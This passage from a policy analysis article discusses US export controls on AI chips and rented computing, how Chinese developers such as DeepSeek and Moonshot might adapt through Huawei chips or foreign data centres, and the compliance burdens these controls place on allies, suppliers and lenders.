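The November rule doesn't affect chips that Chinese companies already own and keep in China. DeepSeek could repeat the whole training of V3 on its 2,048 H800s in 57 days without anyone's permission. Triolo expects the number of Nvidia chips still available to developers to be one of the main limits on the size of their next models. That number could grow under the January policy.

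Chinese processors are the longer-term alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 100 to 140 times the capacity that the threshold allows for rented computing. In theory, this one site could replace all the overseas capacity that a company like Moonshot could lose.

Peak speed is a poor guide to how a pretraining run would perform there, however, because performance also depends heavily on how reliably the chips work together. Triolo says the Chinese chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training, and that nobody yet knows whether Huawei-based systems can run reliably for long periods. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out. The site also has to serve other customers, so no developer can count on using all of it.

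Serving users and generating attempts for RL are the easiest stages to move to Huawei's chips, because neither needs thousands of chips working in sync. A developer with a limited supply of Nvidia chips could move this work first and keep the Nvidia chips for pretraining. Most of the chips in an RL run like Beam's generate attempts, so most of them might not have to be Nvidia's.

Z.AI and DeepSeek have already been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Chan thinks developers who have moved to Chinese chips will have an advantage over those who haven't. He expects Chinese models to fall further behind the leading American ones in the near term, but thinks the move could leave China's AI industry less exposed to foreign restrictions. He thinks the real test will be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

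The November rule is also meant to slow this down. Foreign factories have to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes two of the ways to show otherwise for chip designers in China and some other countries, and these designers generally need US government approval. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. The rule doesn't affect chips that China can make with its own factories and equipment.

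### Moving the work to other countries

When the United States restricted sales to China, the chips went to Malaysia, and computing could shift to other countries again. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe. But the rule on rented computing applies worldwide, so a data centre in Norway that uses Nvidia chips needs the same licence as one in Thailand. Moving to another country helps a Chinese developer only if the operator there doesn't know who the customer is, doesn't care, or uses chips outside American control.

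Hardly any large data centre can avoid the rule by choosing different chips. AnJie Broad lists Nvidia's products from the A100 to the GB300 and AMD's MI300X and MI325X among the controlled chips. The controls also apply to chips inside foreign products, so assembling the servers abroad doesn't avoid them.

Hidden ownership is the more serious weakness. A Chinese developer can rent through a reseller or have a company in a third country train the model on its behalf. The rule covers both arrangements, but the supplier and the data centre have to discover them. An operator who wants the business has little reason to look closely, so the agency presumes knowledge when information is missing. The agency also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips.

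Pretraining is the hardest stage to hide in this way. A run that needs thousands of connected chips for months requires a large contract that few suppliers can fill, and the data centre's operator will usually want to know who is paying. Fine-tuning a model for a week on 200 chips looks like thousands of other customers' jobs. The threshold is high enough to exempt most such jobs, which saves operators a lot of checking but leaves the later stages largely unrestricted.

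### Costs to allies and suppliers

The controls also affect companies with no connection to China. Suppliers must collect information about their customers' customers, and data centres must track each tenant's owner and computing use. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a missing licence can delay a project, reduce its income and lower the value of the chips that secure the loan. Data centres in Europe can still buy American chips for ordinary customers, but Katten advises them to write restrictions on Chinese use into their contracts.

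Southeast Asia loses more from the controls. GSMinfo cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has told partners to stop supplying servers to four countries in the region. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300 has fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The fall is small and could have other causes, but if Chinese demand disappears, developers elsewhere will get cheaper computing.

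The controls also burden close partners of the United States. Israeli chip designers can't qualify as "authorized" under the new manufacturing provisions, so Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for any that don't already have the government's approval. The United Arab Emirates gets much better treatment. Most shipments there need a licence, but the agency's default is to grant one, and some approved buyers need none.

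The agency's reading of the 2023 rule creates problems for companies over past deals, even if they change what they do now. The agency encourages companies that supplied chips for Chinese renters to report themselves, although many had understood from its own guidance that renting was legal. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before self-reporting.
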